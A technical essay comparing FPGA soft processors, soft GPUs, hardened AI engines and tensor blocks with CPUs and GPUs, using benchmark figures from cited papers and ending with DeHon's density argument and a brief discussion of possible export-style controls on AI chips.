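BOOM's results may be poor because it was designed for silicon, so they don't show that out-of-order execution is a bad idea on FPGAs. Wong kept the general organization of an out-of-order processor but changed the parts that would waste the most soft logic. One was the register file, since memories with two write ports need so many resources on an FPGA. Wong divided the arithmetic units into clusters and gave each cluster its own register file. Each cluster writes its results to its own file, so each file needs only one write port.

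On SPECint2000, the resulting processor does 2.7 times as much work per clock cycle as the Nios II/f. Its clock is slower, so it is 2.2 times as fast overall, and it takes up 6.5 times the area. If the work can be divided among many processors, Nios II/f cores filling the same area would therefore do about three times as much. Wong's design makes sense for a program that can't be divided, or in a system where the processor is a small part of the total area. In the smallest practical computer that Wong built around a Nios II/f, the processor took up a third of the area, and most of the rest was the memory controller and the connections between parts. Replacing the processor with Wong's would make this computer 2.9 times as large.

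*An Open Source FPGA-Optimized Out-of-Order RISC-V Soft Processor* (Mashimo, Fujita and colleagues, 2019) describes RSD, a completed processor of this kind. RSD runs at 95 MHz on a small 28 nm FPGA and uses 15,379 lookup tables, not counting its caches. An otherwise identical version that kept its internal tables in registers and soft logic, instead of the FPGA's memories, used 28,166.

Mashimo and colleagues compared RSD with BOOM and with OPA, another out-of-order processor designed for FPGAs. The benchmark was Dhrystone, an old and very small program whose results come in DMIPS:

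| Processor | Clock (MHz) | DMIPS per MHz | DMIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 95 | 2.04 | 194 |
| OPA | 134 | 0.58 | 78 |
| BOOM | 72 | 1.06 | 76 |

OPA has the fastest clock because its designer left out most of the branch prediction and the queue of pending memory writes, which designers normally build as a CAM. The extra cycles from both omissions slowed OPA far more than the faster clock helped. The test conditions were favorable to all three processors because their main memory responded in one cycle.

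NaxRiscv, a newer open design, appears to be about twice as fast as RSD. SpinalHDL reports that the 64-bit version reaches about 400 DMIPS with 17,900 lookup tables on an FPGA of the same generation. The two groups used different compilers and speed grades, so the true ratio could be somewhat lower.

### A processor for a single program

Langhammer and colleagues at Altera took the opposite approach in *Minimum RISC-V*. They removed almost everything that was not essential, accepted a high CPI and relied on a very fast clock, rather than adding hardware to lower CPI.

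Langhammer and colleagues began with a general-purpose core that has eight pipeline stages. In such a core, an instruction often needs a result that an earlier instruction has not finished computing (a data hazard). Most processors have forwarding circuits, which pass a new result directly to the instruction that needs it, and interlocks, which make an instruction wait if the result is not ready. This core has neither, so the program must include instructions that do nothing, called NOPs, to fill the time until each result is ready. One instruction can need up to four NOPs after it. The core also has no branch prediction, so each branch taken wastes several cycles.

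This core uses 424 to 447 ALMs and runs at 658 to 706 MHz on the fastest grade of Agilex 5. It executes nearly all the basic RISC-V instructions, but not the ones that operating systems need.

The second step was to tailor the core to one program:

1. Langhammer and colleagues compiled the program as usual. They then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to insert the NOPs and correct the branch addresses.
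2. They rewrote every instruction in a wide format with a separate field for each kind of information and one bit for each operation. An instruction in this format can be over 100 bits long.
3. They removed the bits that never change in this program, which usually left 50 or more.
4. The FPGA software then deleted all the logic that these instructions never use.

The new format already contains the decoded signals, so the core doesn't need an instruction decoder, which saves about 100 ALMs. Much of the arithmetic unit can also be removed, because a given program needs only some operations. A quicksort program, for example, uses only nine. The core built for it has 170 to 178 ALMs, about 60% fewer than the general-purpose version, and its clock is faster because signals travel shorter distances.

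The tailored core can no longer run other programs. It can't decode standard RISC-V code, and it lacks the circuits for any operation that quicksort doesn't use. Its owner can make a core for another program, but has to run the FPGA software again each time.

### The quicksort results

Langhammer and colleagues measured the time to sort 200 numbers on an Agilex 5. These results are for numbers in pseudo-random order:

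| Processor | ALMs | Clock (MHz) | CPI | Time (µs) | ALMs × time, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nios II/f | 1,006 | 445 | 1.68 | 81 | 3.4 |
| Nios V/c | 336 | 675 | 6.84 | 276 | 3.9 |
| Tailored core, five stages | 207 | 478 | 2.85 | 151 | 1.3 |
| Tailored core, eight stages | 170 | 784 | 4.38 | 141 | 1.0 |

The eight-stage core has the fastest clock, but it takes 141 microseconds to finish the sort, while the older Nios II/f takes 81. Only 23% of the eight-stage core's 110,607 cycles execute real instructions. NOPs take up half, and branches take up the remaining 28%. The five-stage core wastes fewer cycles, so it is nearly as fast at a much lower clock speed.

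The tailored core compares best in the last column, which takes its small size into account. (The row combines two builds, 178 ALMs at 784 MHz and 170 ALMs at 775 MHz, but this changes the result by less than 5%.) Most of the advantage comes from the tailoring, however. The general-purpose version has the same stages, so it should take the same number of cycles. At 706 MHz that would be 157 microseconds, and with 424 ALMs its relative cost would be 2.8, only about 20% better than the Nios II/f. The design would therefore offer little to someone who wants to run arbitrary programs.

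Quicksort is a hard test because its short loops contain many branches. Langhammer and colleagues found a CPI of 1.96 for a fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, but they did not build a tailored core for it. They did build one that solves small systems of linear equations in floating-point arithmetic. It uses 298 ALMs and one DSP block and runs at 668 MHz. It takes 1,815 cycles, or 2.7 microseconds, to solve four equations, and only 133 of those cycles start a floating-point operation.

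### Memory runs out before logic

Each tailored core needs about six of the FPGA's small memory blocks: two for the program, two for the registers and two for data. An Agilex 5 has about 140 ALMs for every memory block, so six blocks come with

6 × 140 = 840 ALMs.

Langhammer and colleagues fit the core's logic into a rectangle of 240 ALMs beside its memory. Filling the chip with these cores therefore uses up the memory while more than 70% of the soft logic is still free.

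An Agilex 5 with 100,000 ALMs has enough logic for 417 cores but would hold only about 119. The cores ran at 724 MHz in a tightly packed group of five. At that speed and 4.38 cycles per instruction, each core would execute 165 million useful instructions per second, and 119 cores would execute about 20 billion. Each core has 4 kilobytes of data memory.

The Nios II/f does better by this measure. About 99 of them fit on the same chip, if each needs no more than the seven memory blocks that come with 1,006 ALMs. Together they would sort 1.2 million lists per second, compared with about 780,000 for the tailored cores. If the tailored core used only four memory blocks, a full chip of them would sort nearly as many lists as the Nios II/f cores. The small tailored core is useful in a design that needs the remaining logic for something else, the use Langhammer and colleagues had in mind, but not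 for getting the most computing out of a whole FPGA.

### Arrays of more than a thousand processors

Two groups have each filled a large FPGA, the 16 nm Xilinx VU9P, with small processors. The chip has about 1.2 million lookup tables, 2,160 memory blocks of 4 kilobytes and 960 of 32 kilobytes. Amazon rents out computers with up to eight of these chips.

*GRVI Phalanx* (Gray, 2016) introduced the first of these designs on a smaller chip. Its processor, GRVI, is a 32-bit RISC-V core that uses only 320 lookup tables. Gray saved area by having neighboring cores share parts that programs rarely use, such as the multiplier. The chip had enough logic for 750 cores but only enough memory blocks for 400. The VU9P has larger memory blocks, which eased this limit, and in a later paper, also called *GRVI Phalanx*, Gray fit 1,680 cores on that chip.

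Ben Abdelhamid's design, SPARKLE, has 1,024 cores of a different type, called barrel processors. Each core runs 16 threads in turn, one instruction from each. By the time a thread's turn comes again, its previous instruction has finished, so the core needs no forwarding, branch prediction or NOPs. As long as all 16 threads have work, the core's CPI is 1. Sixteen sets of registers would take up a lot of soft logic, but they fit in one memory block.

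| VU9P filled with | GRVI | SPARKLE |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 1,680 | 1,024 |
| Clock, single core (MHz) | 375 | over 650 |
| Clock, full array (MHz) | 250 | 400 |
| Lookup tables used | about 800,000 | about 800,000 |
| Peak instructions per second | 420 billion | about 400 billion |
| Memory per core | 16 KB, plus 4 KB of program memory for every two cores | 4 KB for 16 threads |

Gray expected the three-stage version of GRVI to take about 1.6 cycles per instruction, which would lower its throughput to about 260 billion instructions per second. SPARKLE could stay close to its peak throughput, but only for work that divides into 16,384 threads, each running at 25 million instructions per second. Each thread's share of its core's memory is 256 bytes, although threads that run the same program can share one copy of it.

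Filling the chip also reduced the clock speed by a third or more in both cases. According to Langhammer and colleagues, Ben Abdelhamid and colleagues have since designed barrel processors that reach 737 MHz. But a full array of them would probably be slower too.

Langhammer and colleagues point out that neither project reported results for real programs, so it is hard to say how fast these arrays would run them. Gray ran a matrix multiplication on all 1,680 cores and measured 31 to 40 watts, but gave no running time. Neither array has data caches, so programs must themselves move data between the small memories.

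The number of cores means little on its own. Tom's Hardware's *6,000 RISC-V Cores on a Xilinx FPGA Break the CoreScore World Record* describes a contest to fit as many copies of SERV, a tiny RISC-V core, as possible on one chip. The previous record was 5,087 on a board with a VU9P, three times as many cores as Gray's array. But SERV handles one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers takes at least 32 cycles.

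Some processor arrays do only one job. *A 475 MHz Manycore FPGA Accelerator for RTL Simulation* (Kashani, Emami and Kamahori, 2024) describes putting up to 225 custom processors on an FPGA card to simulate new chip designs. Much of the effort went into placing the processors around the shell, a large fixed circuit that connects the card to its host computer.

### Soft GPUs

A core in one of these arrays uses most of its logic to fetch and decode instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) avoids much of this overhead because one instruction controls many arithmetic units, each working on different data. This design suits an FPGA well because DSP blocks can serve as the arithmetic units and memory blocks can hold the registers.

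Early soft GPUs did not benefit much from this. According to *A Statically and Dynamically Scalable Soft GPGPU* (2024), they often used 50,000 to 300,000 lookup tables and typically ran at 30 to 100 MHz. *eGPU* (Langhammer and Constantinides, 2023) instead presents a soft GPU designed around the FPGA's hard blocks. It runs 512 threads, uses 5,600 ALMs and 24 DSP blocks, and reaches 770 MHz. The 2024 paper compares a later version with an ordinary soft processor and finds the eGPU generally better, even after accounting for its larger size.

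Langhammer, Baeckler and Bozman (2025), in *A 950 MHz SIMT Soft Processor*, increased the clock speed to over 950 MHz on an Agilex 7, close to the 1 GHz limit of the chip's memories and DSP blocks. One version uses about 7,000 ALMs, 99 memory blocks and 32 DSP blocks. It handles only whole numbers and other fixed-point values. If each 32-bit multiplier takes two DSP blocks, as on the Agilex 5, this GPU has 16 of them and can do at most

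16 × 950 million ≈ 15 billion

multiplications per second. That is about 150 million per memory block, compared with 28 million useful instructions per second for the tailored quicksort core. A soft GPU therefore makes better use of scarce memory blocks, but only on work where many threads do the same thing at the same time.

### Hard processors on the same chip

Many FPGAs also contain hard Arm processors, which run ordinary software much faster than any processor the owner could build in the surrounding logic. In Wong's comparison, the Cortex-A9 on a Cyclone V was 2.8 times as fast as his out-of-order soft processor and about 6 times as fast as the Nios II/f. Wong's processor did more work per clock cycle than the Cortex-A9, which was faster only because of its higher clock speed.

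The difference has probably grown since then. The Nios II/f went from 245 MHz on the 40 nm FPGA to 445 MHz on the Agilex 5, which is 1.8 times as fast. The fastest hard cores on the Agilex 5 are Cortex-A76 cores, which run at up to 1.8 GHz. That is 2.25 times the clock speed of the Cortex-A9, and the Cortex-A76 does far more work per cycle.

Soft processors can still add computing capacity when the work can be split among many cores. Gray reports that 80 GRVI cores fit on the Zynq 7020, a small FPGA with two hard Cortex-A9 cores, but gives no clock speed. If the GRVI cores ran at 125 MHz and did as much per cycle as the Nios II/f, their combined throughput would be about three times that of the two Arm cores. But each GRVI core would have only a few kilobytes of memory, while the Arm cores can run Linux.

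### How a full FPGA compares with a server processor

AMD's EPYC 9965, a server processor from 2024, has 192 cores with a base clock of 2.25 GHz. If each core did only as much per cycle as Haswell, the whole chip would match

192 × 2.25 / 4.3 ≈ 100

Haswell cores at 4.3 GHz. The real figure is higher, because newer cores do more per cycle.

An FPGA full of capable soft processors would fall far short of this. Wong's processor takes up about 1.5% of the largest Stratix 10, a 14 nm FPGA, so at most 66 copies would fit. One Haswell core is 48.7 times as fast as Wong's processor, so 66 copies would equal 1.4 Haswell cores, or a little over 1% of the server processor. The processor's clock speed on the Stratix 10 might be double what Wong projected for a 40 nm FPGA, which would raise the share to about 3%.

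Small cores do better. If each of the 1,680 GRVI cores on a VU9P were as fast as a Nios II/f, which has nearly the same clock speed, together they would equal

1,680 × 0.45 / 48.7 ≈ 16

Haswell cores, or about a sixth of the server processor. This estimate is optimistic because SPECint2000 programs would not fit in the array's small memories. The amount of general-purpose computing an FPGA can do therefore varies by a factor of about ten, depending on whether its programs can run as thousands of small pieces or need full-size processors with large memories.

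## Chips that add hardened AI blocks to the FPGA

An FPGA full of soft processors is a poor substitute for a server processor, but neural networks need much less of the control logic that soft processors waste area on. Neural networks mostly multiply and add small numbers, in an order the designer knows in advance. Around 2020, FPGA makers began to put fixed circuits for this arithmetic on their chips. Intel's Stratix 10 NX and AMD's Versal VC1902, two of these chips, each have a peak of about 140 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. The doctoral thesis *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026) describes matrix-multiplication designs for both chips that reached about half of this peak in simulation.

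### DSP blocks and tensor blocks

DSP blocks began as circuits for filters and wireless communication. Numbers of 8 bits or fewer are usually enough for neural networks. They waste most of an 18-bit multiplier, but designers can divide it into several small multipliers with little extra area. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning* (Boutros, Arora and Betz, 2024) describes a research design in which a block for two 18-bit multiplications could also do four 9-bit or eight 4-bit ones. The block grew by 12%, which adds only 0.6% to the area of a chip with many DSP blocks. Accelerators that used it ran 1.3 times as fast with 9-bit numbers and 1.6 times as fast with 4-bit ones. Altera's Agilex and AMD's Versal families later added similar modes, which do four and three small multiplications per block respectively. Intel had already added 32-bit floating-point arithmetic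 to its DSP blocks for scientific computing.

The connections to the programmable wiring limit how many multipliers a block can hold. Thirty 8-bit multipliers need 60 numbers at every clock tick, or 480 wires, and every wire needs switches that take up silicon. The tensor block in the Stratix 10 NX has 30 multipliers but takes in only ten 8-bit numbers per tick through the programmable wiring. It works like this:

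1. Registers inside the block hold 30 numbers from one matrix, ten for each of three dot-product units. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results.)
2. At each tick, ten numbers from the other matrix arrive and go to all three units.
3. Each unit multiplies them by its own ten stored numbers and adds the products to a running total.
4. Meanwhile, a second set of registers fills with the next 30 numbers, which come from the neighboring block over dedicated wires.

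This only works if the design uses each stored number many times. Up to 36 blocks form a chain, and filling the registers of a full chain takes 36 × 3 = 108 ticks. If the design finishes using the stored numbers sooner than that, the multipliers are idle until the next set has loaded.

The chip has 3,960 tensor blocks. At 600 MHz, its peak is therefore

3,960 × 30 × 2 × 600 million ≈ 143 TOPS.

Intel's *Real Performance of FPGAs Tops GPUs in the Race to Accelerate AI* gives double that, 286 TOPS, for 4-bit numbers. The tensor blocks replace all the DSP blocks on this chip but lack the older modes for filters, so the chip is worse at the signal processing that DSP blocks were meant for.

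The newer Agilex 5 is a compromise, with DSP blocks that can compute several dot products at once but keep many of the traditional modes. Achronix, a smaller FPGA maker, puts arithmetic blocks like Intel's into its Speedster7t chips and calls them "machine learning processors". They contain multipliers, adders and accumulators. Each also has its own memory, so some of the numbers never have to cross the programmable wiring.

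### AI engines

AMD put its AI hardware beside the soft logic instead of inside it. Its VC1902 chip has 400 AI engines in 8 rows of 50. Each engine is a small processor that can start up to seven instructions per clock cycle, and its vector unit can do 128 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per cycle. An engine has 16 kilobytes of memory for its program and 32 for data, and it can read its neighbors' data memories directly. Switches carry data between engines that are farther apart. A network-on-chip, a set of fixed data routes, connects the whole chip to external memory, so designers don't have to build those long routes out of programmable wiring.

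The engines have their own clock, which runs at 1.25 GHz however slow the soft logic is. Their peak is

400 × 128 × 2 × 1.25 billion = 128 TOPS.

The chip's 1,968 ordinary DSP blocks add only 7 TOPS. AMD has since introduced a second generation of engines, called AIE-ML. Taka cites a matrix-multiplication design that reached 165 TOPS on them.

### Peak rates beside GPUs

The next table compares the two FPGAs with Nvidia GPUs. The Tesla T4 is close to the Stratix 10 NX in age and process, and the A100 uses a 7 nm process like the VC1902. The B200, from 2024, represents more recent AI accelerators:

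| Chip | Process | Peak 8-bit TOPS | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratix 10 NX | 14 nm | 143 | 512 | 125 |
| T4 | 12 nm | 130 | 320 | 70 |
| Versal VC1902 | 7 nm | 135 | 102 | 165 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 624 | 1,555 | 400 |
| B200 | 4 nm | 4,500 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The FPGA figures come from Taka. The A100's peak and power come from *FPGAs and Picojoules* (Borras, Barley and colleagues, 2026), and most of the other GPU figures come from Nvidia's specifications.

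The Stratix 10 NX matched the T4, a GPU of its time, on peak arithmetic, but the T4 needed little more than half the power. The A100 has 4.6 times the peak arithmetic of the VC1902 and 15 times the memory bandwidth, for 2.4 times the power. GPUs have also improved much faster than FPGAs since then, and the B200's peak is 33 times that of the VC1902.

GPUs have another advantage that the table leaves out. According to *LEONARDO* (2023), a description of a European supercomputer, the A100 can double its rate on networks where two of every four consecutive weights are zero, because it skips the zeros. The tensor blocks on the Stratix 10 NX can't do this, though AMD's second-generation AI engines can.

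### How much of the peak a program gets

Peak rates assume that every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle. Boutros and colleagues call the rate on an actual task the effective throughput. In their example, a unit that multiplies eight pairs of numbers at once wastes a quarter of its capacity on lists of six. Multipliers also sit idle while they wait for data.

Multiplying large matrices should come closest to the peak, because it uses every number many times. It also accounts for up to 90% of the running time of neural networks. Taka tuned designs for both FPGAs and got 77 TOPS on the VC1902's AI engines and 68 on the Stratix 10 NX, or 60% and 48% of their respective peaks. These are simulated speeds for matrices that already fit in the chip's own memory, so they leave out any delays from loading data.

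On the Stratix 10 NX, nearly all of the loss comes from three causes. The design uses 3,456 of the 3,960 tensor blocks. One block in every 18 only loads data for the others. And the clock runs at 349 MHz, not 600. Together these give

3,456 × 17/18 × 30 × 2 × 349 million ≈ 68 TOPS,

which is the simulated result. The slow clock costs more than the other two causes combined. A tensor block can't run faster than the programmable wiring that feeds it, which is the same problem that kept DSP blocks from saving time in Kuon and Rose's experiment.

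The AI engines avoid this problem. When Taka lowered the clock of the soft logic from 290 to 250 MHz, throughput fell by less than 1.5%. It fell sharply only below 250 MHz. The difficulty is getting data in and out, because only 39 of the array's 50 columns connect to the soft logic. Taka's design reduces the data that has to cross by sending each piece of input to several engines at once and adding up partial results inside the array. Of the 400 engines, 312 multiply, 78 only add, and 10 are unused. The 312 that multiply have a peak of 100 TOPS, but each takes 1,075 ticks for a block of work that would ideally take 1,024, which lowers this to 95 TOPS. Taka attributes most of the remaining loss to engines waiting for each other when they need the same memory bank.

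Performance also depends heavily on the software. An earlier design called CHARM used only 192 of the engines on the same chip because of congested connections, and would have reached about 35 TOPS at the same clock speed. Better planning therefore more than doubled the speed on the same hardware. AMD's tools could not fit five of Taka's ten best designs into the chip's memories until Taka specified which memories to use. The Stratix 10 NX was even harder to program. Intel had no high-level tool for its tensor blocks, so the design took about 40 times as many lines of code as the one for the VC1902. Each attempt to compile a design took three to six hours for either chip.

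The tools estimate about 82 watts for the VC1902 and 51 for the Stratix 10 NX, which gives 0.94 and 1.33 TOPS per watt. The A100's peak is 1.56. If it also reached only 60% of its peak while drawing full power, it would get 0.94, the same as the VC1902. I don't think this match means much, because the A100's 400 watts include its memory, but the FPGAs' energy efficiency does seem to be in the same range as a GPU's for large matrix multiplications.

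### Small batches favor the FPGA

GPUs depend on large batches for high utilization, but batching makes each input wait longer. For example, when Nvidia's V100 runs ResNet-50 on eight images at a time instead of one, throughput triples, but each result takes 2.2 times as long.

Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, most of whom worked for Intel, compared the Stratix 10 NX with GPUs on tasks that don't allow this wait in *Beyond Peak Performance* (2020). They adapted Brainwave, a soft processor that Microsoft designed for neural networks, to use tensor blocks, and kept all the weights in the FPGA's own memory. The networks were mostly recurrent networks, which process speech or text one step at a time and were common before today's language models.

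| Inputs processed together | Speed compared with T4 | Speed compared with V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 times | 12 times |
| 32 | 5 times | 2 times |

The T4 has nearly the same peak performance as the FPGA, so it must have used no more than about 5% of that peak in a typical test with six inputs. A GPU generally moves data from memory to the arithmetic units and back for each operation, while an FPGA can pass it directly from one block to the next.

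With 32 inputs, the advantage over the V100 had already shrunk to a factor of two, and it would probably disappear with a few hundred. It also depends on the network fitting on the chip. The Stratix 10 NX has 16.75 megabytes of memory, enough for about 17 million 8-bit weights. A language model with 8 billion weights would need nearly 480 of these chips.

Athur, Pawar and Arora (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Performance of FPGAs for ML Workloads Using Vitis AI*, tested how fast FPGAs run with AMD's ready-made software, which requires no circuit design. Neither of their FPGAs had AI engines. The larger one, an Alveo U55C, has a peak of 26 TOPS. One core of the third version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU v3) was on average 1.37 times as fast as the U55C at classifying three images at a time. The TPU card has eight cores, and if all of them ran at that speed, it would process about 11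 times as many images as the FPGA.

Both chips used less than 35% of their peak performance. The TPU reached 55% on ResNet-50 when it processed 512 images at a time, a batch size the FPGA software did not support. The FPGA did better among small devices, where a Kria KV260 board was on average 5.2 times as fast as Google's Edge TPU, perhaps because the Edge TPU has too little memory for the larger networks.

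The software had more serious gaps. It could not run transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on FPGAs without AI engines. AMD had also dropped support for the U55C in newer versions only a few years after the card came out. Someone with a stock of older FPGAs might therefore have to rewrite much of this software.

### Language models mostly wait for memory

The AI blocks do little to speed up a language model that writes for one user, because memory bandwidth is the limit. The model rereads its weights for every token, so with 8-bit weights it does only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per byte read. The VC1902 can read 102 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 0.2 TOPS, or about 0.15% of its peak. An A100 reaches about 3 TOPS, or 0.5% of its peak.

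FPGA makers do sell chips with fast stacked memory, known as HBM. But Borras and colleagues say these chips are difficult to get running, and that a generation of HBM is supported for only two to three years, compared with five to six for an FPGA.

Several groups have compared FPGAs that have this memory with GPUs. In the next table, a speed above 1 means that the FPGA is faster, and an energy figure above 1 means that the GPU uses more energy for each token:

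| FPGA | GPU | Model | FPGA speed / GPU speed | GPU energy / FPGA energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alveo U55C | A40 | six models, short text | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Alveo U55C | A40 | six models, long text | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| Alveo U280 | V100S | LLaMA-2 7B | – | 6.0 |
| Versal VHK158 | A100 | LLaMA-2 7B | 1.2 | – |
| Alveo V80 | several | Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.1–3.3 | 3.1–6.6 |

The U55C figures come from *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The two LLaMA-2 rows describe a design called FlightLLM, as reported in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, and the last row comes from *LUT-LLM* (2025). None of these FPGAs has AI engines.

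The results differ so much partly because some groups set up the GPU better than others. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for the chip company HyperAccel, gave the A40 optimized software and the same 4-bit weights as the FPGA, so both chips read the same number of bytes. FlightLLM's FPGA reads weights that average only 3.5 bits and skips many of them. *LUT-LLM* replaces most of the arithmetic with table lookups, using models retrained for this. It also acknowledges that recent GPU software has reduced the advantage FPGAs once had.

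*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports an even more lopsided comparison. An FPGA ran a small language model at 643 tokens per second, while an RTX 5090, a much newer and larger GPU, reached 407 and used nine times the energy per token. But the GPU used 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the FPGA used integer arithmetic. The model was also designed for sparse, low-energy execution, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. I would rely most on the A40 comparison because its conditions were the most even.

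The A40 GPU's memory is only 1.5 times as fast as the U55C FPGA's, yet the GPU wrote short texts 2.7 times as fast on average. With models of 3 to 8 billion weights, the GPU used 70 to 76% of its memory bandwidth, and the FPGA only 45 to 55%. The FPGA read weights nearly as fast as its memory connections allowed, but it also spent 5 to 15 milliseconds per token on work that reads no weights, such as choosing the next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this work took about a quarter of the time per token. The gap grew with longer texts because the FPGA repeatedly reads its stored data about the earlier text.

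More multipliers would not have helped, since the design used only 26% of the FPGA's DSP blocks. The design saved energy because the A40 GPU drew 4.7 times as much power on average. That is a fairly good result for a 16 nm FPGA against an 8 nm GPU.

Yang and colleagues also tested one of the main arguments for FPGAs, that they can adopt new number formats after manufacture. The U55C came out in 2021, and the 4-bit format in their test became a standard in 2023. A new bitstream let the board multiply these weights directly, which made it 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. The A40 has no circuits for the format either, but its software saves the same memory traffic by storing the weights in 4 bits and converting them just before multiplying. When memory is the bottleneck, a GPU can get most of the benefit of a new format through software.

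All the U55C results are for one user at a time. If a company batches requests from many users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, and Yang and colleagues say their design would need more multipliers. The A100's peak arithmetic rate, which is 4.6 times the VC1902's and 24 times the U55C's, would then matter much more.

An FPGA can also do just part of the work. *Understand and Accelerate Memory Processing Pipeline for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) combines an FPGA with a GPU and gives the FPGA tasks such as searching stored text. This reduced energy use by a factor of 1.07 to 4.66 relative to the baseline systems, depending on the method.

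### Has hardening closed the gap?

Hardened AI blocks have closed much of the efficiency gap between FPGAs and custom chips for neural networks. According to Taka, matrix multiplication with CHARM on the VC1902 used up to 7.2 times less energy than on a conventional FPGA, and up to 1.7 times less than on an A100 GPU. Taka also proposes a new kind of tensor block that can skip zero weights. In a modeled FPGA, matrix multipliers made of these blocks took up as little as an eleventh of the area of versions made from soft logic and DSP blocks, and ran at up to five times the clock speed. The speed gain is larger than Kuon and Rose found for DSP blocks, probably because dedicated wires between the new blocks replace some of the programmable ones.

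But most of this performance comes from circuits that can't be reconfigured, so the hardened chips have closed the gap mostly by becoming less like FPGAs. The AI engines supply 128 of the VC1902's 135 TOPS, and the other 5% comes from DSP blocks, which are also fixed circuits. In Taka's design, the soft logic mainly stores the matrices and passes them to the engines. AMD also sells a later version of the engines without any FPGA, in its Ryzen AI processors for PCs. Taka measured 38 TOPS on one of these, 76% of its peak of 50, so the engines don't need soft logic to work well.

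The engines are also much less useful for other arithmetic. On 32-bit floating-point numbers, each does 8 multiply-accumulates per tick instead of 128, which lowers the array's peak to 8 trillion operations per second. For a particle-physics calculation, *Cascade Pipeline for Leading-Order Matrix Element Evaluation on AMD Versal AI Engine* (2026) projects that an A100 would be 21.8 times as fast as the array and use 7.5 times less energy. Tensor blocks are even more specialized because they don't execute programs.

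If governments required built-in controls on AI chips, makers could probably add them to AI engines in much the same way as to a GPU. Each engine runs a loaded program and receives all its data through fixed connections, so a control circuit could refuse to load unapproved programs or count how much work the engines do. A tensor block would be harder to control because it has no program to check. The maker could instead design the circuit that loads the bitstream to reject unapproved designs that use many tensor blocks, but users could evade this rule by dividing the work among several chips. I haven't found any test of such controls on an FPGA.

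DSP blocks would be the hardest to restrict, since radios and many other ordinary products depend on them. An owner with only DSP blocks could still get up to 26 TOPS from a U55C, about 4% of an A100's peak. Controls on new chips also wouldn't affect the Stratix 10 NX and Versal chips already sold, which keep their full performance for as long as they work and their owners have software for them.

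## FPGAs against CPUs and GPUs on the same task

Copying a processor onto an FPGA wastes most of the silicon, but an FPGA configured as a circuit for one task executes no instructions and can outperform a CPU with a much faster clock. *The Density Advantage of Configurable Computing* (DeHon, 2000) gives early examples. The FPGA machines Splash and Splash-2 matched DNA sequences over a hundred times as fast as supercomputers of their time. An Altera FPGA tried 800,000 encryption keys per second, compared with 41,000 for a Pentium.

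### Counting the instructions

One of DeHon's examples is a small signal filter that multiplies the four latest samples by four weights and adds the products. A processor needs 14 instructions for each new sample. Seven do the arithmetic (four multiplications and three additions), and the other seven shift older samples, update addresses, load the new sample and store the result. A circuit that implements the filter directly needs only four multipliers and three adders to produce a result every clock cycle.

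One such circuit would still lose to a modern CPU core. At 300 MHz it delivers 300 million results per second, while a 4 GHz core that completes four instructions per cycle delivers

4 × 4,000 million / 14 ≈ 1,140 million.

The FPGA needs four copies of the filter, or 16 multipliers, to beat that core. Large FPGAs have thousands of multipliers, so this is easy. But CPUs have vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. If the core handles eight samples per instruction, the FPGA needs about 30 copies. The FPGA's advantage therefore depends on how many operations it can do in parallel and how well the CPU's vector instructions fit the task.

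### DeHon's density argument

DeHon explains the FPGA's advantage by how much silicon a processor spends on storing instructions and data. An FPGA cell, with its lookup table, register and share of the wiring, takes up to about as much area as the memory for 25 instructions. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A 32-bit arithmetic unit does the work of 32 cells. Those cells take up as much area as 32 × 25 = 800 instructions.
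2. Each instruction also needs space for a 32-bit result, so the same area holds only 400 instructions with their results.
3. A processor that stores 4,000 instructions and 4,000 results uses as much area as 320 cells. If the FPGA's designer keeps all of those cells busy, they do ten times as much work per clock tick as the arithmetic unit.

The comparison leaves out the rest of the processor, and including it would make the processor look worse. But an instruction takes up a twenty-fifth of the area of an FPGA cell, so a processor can store a large program far more compactly than an FPGA can.

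DeHon also compared two real chips with the same feature size, 0.35 micrometers. The Alpha 21164, a fast processor, could do at most 56 one-bit operations per nanosecond, and the Xilinx XC4085XL FPGA could do 682, about 12 times as many. For complete 64-bit additions, the FPGA's advantage fell to about 3.6 times, because a carry takes a long time to cross 64 bits of soft logic.

Vector instructions have since removed much of this advantage. If each of the 192 cores in AMD's EPYC 9965 starts two 512-bit operations per cycle at 2.25 GHz, the chip does about 440,000 one-bit operations per nanosecond. A VU9P with 1.2 million lookup tables does 480,000 at 400 MHz, if each table does one operation per cycle. The EPYC uses a much newer process, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of chip, but it shows that the factor of 12 no longer applies to chips people own today.

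### Hard multipliers and fixed weights

A hard multiplier can also change which chip wins. The next table gives DeHon's figures for silicon area multiplied by time, relative to a hardwired 16-bit multiplier. Lower is better:

| Chip | Two 16-bit numbers | An 8-bit number and a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired 16-bit multiplier | 1 | 1 |
| FPGA, soft logic only | 130 | 6.6 |
| Signal processor with a hard multiplier | 170 | 170 |
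| Processor without a hard multiplier | 3,500 | 320 |

The processor does so badly because it takes 44 cycles to multiply two 16-bit numbers. A hard multiplier would add only about 2% to its area. If the processor could then multiply once per cycle, its figure would drop from 3,500 to about 80, better than the FPGA's 130. Both processors and FPGAs now have hard multipliers.

The second column shows an advantage that is still hard to reproduce on processors. When one of the numbers being multiplied never changes, the FPGA's designer can leave out the parts of the multiplier that the constant doesn't need. A processor's multiplier is fixed and keeps all its parts, so it doesn't benefit from the constant.

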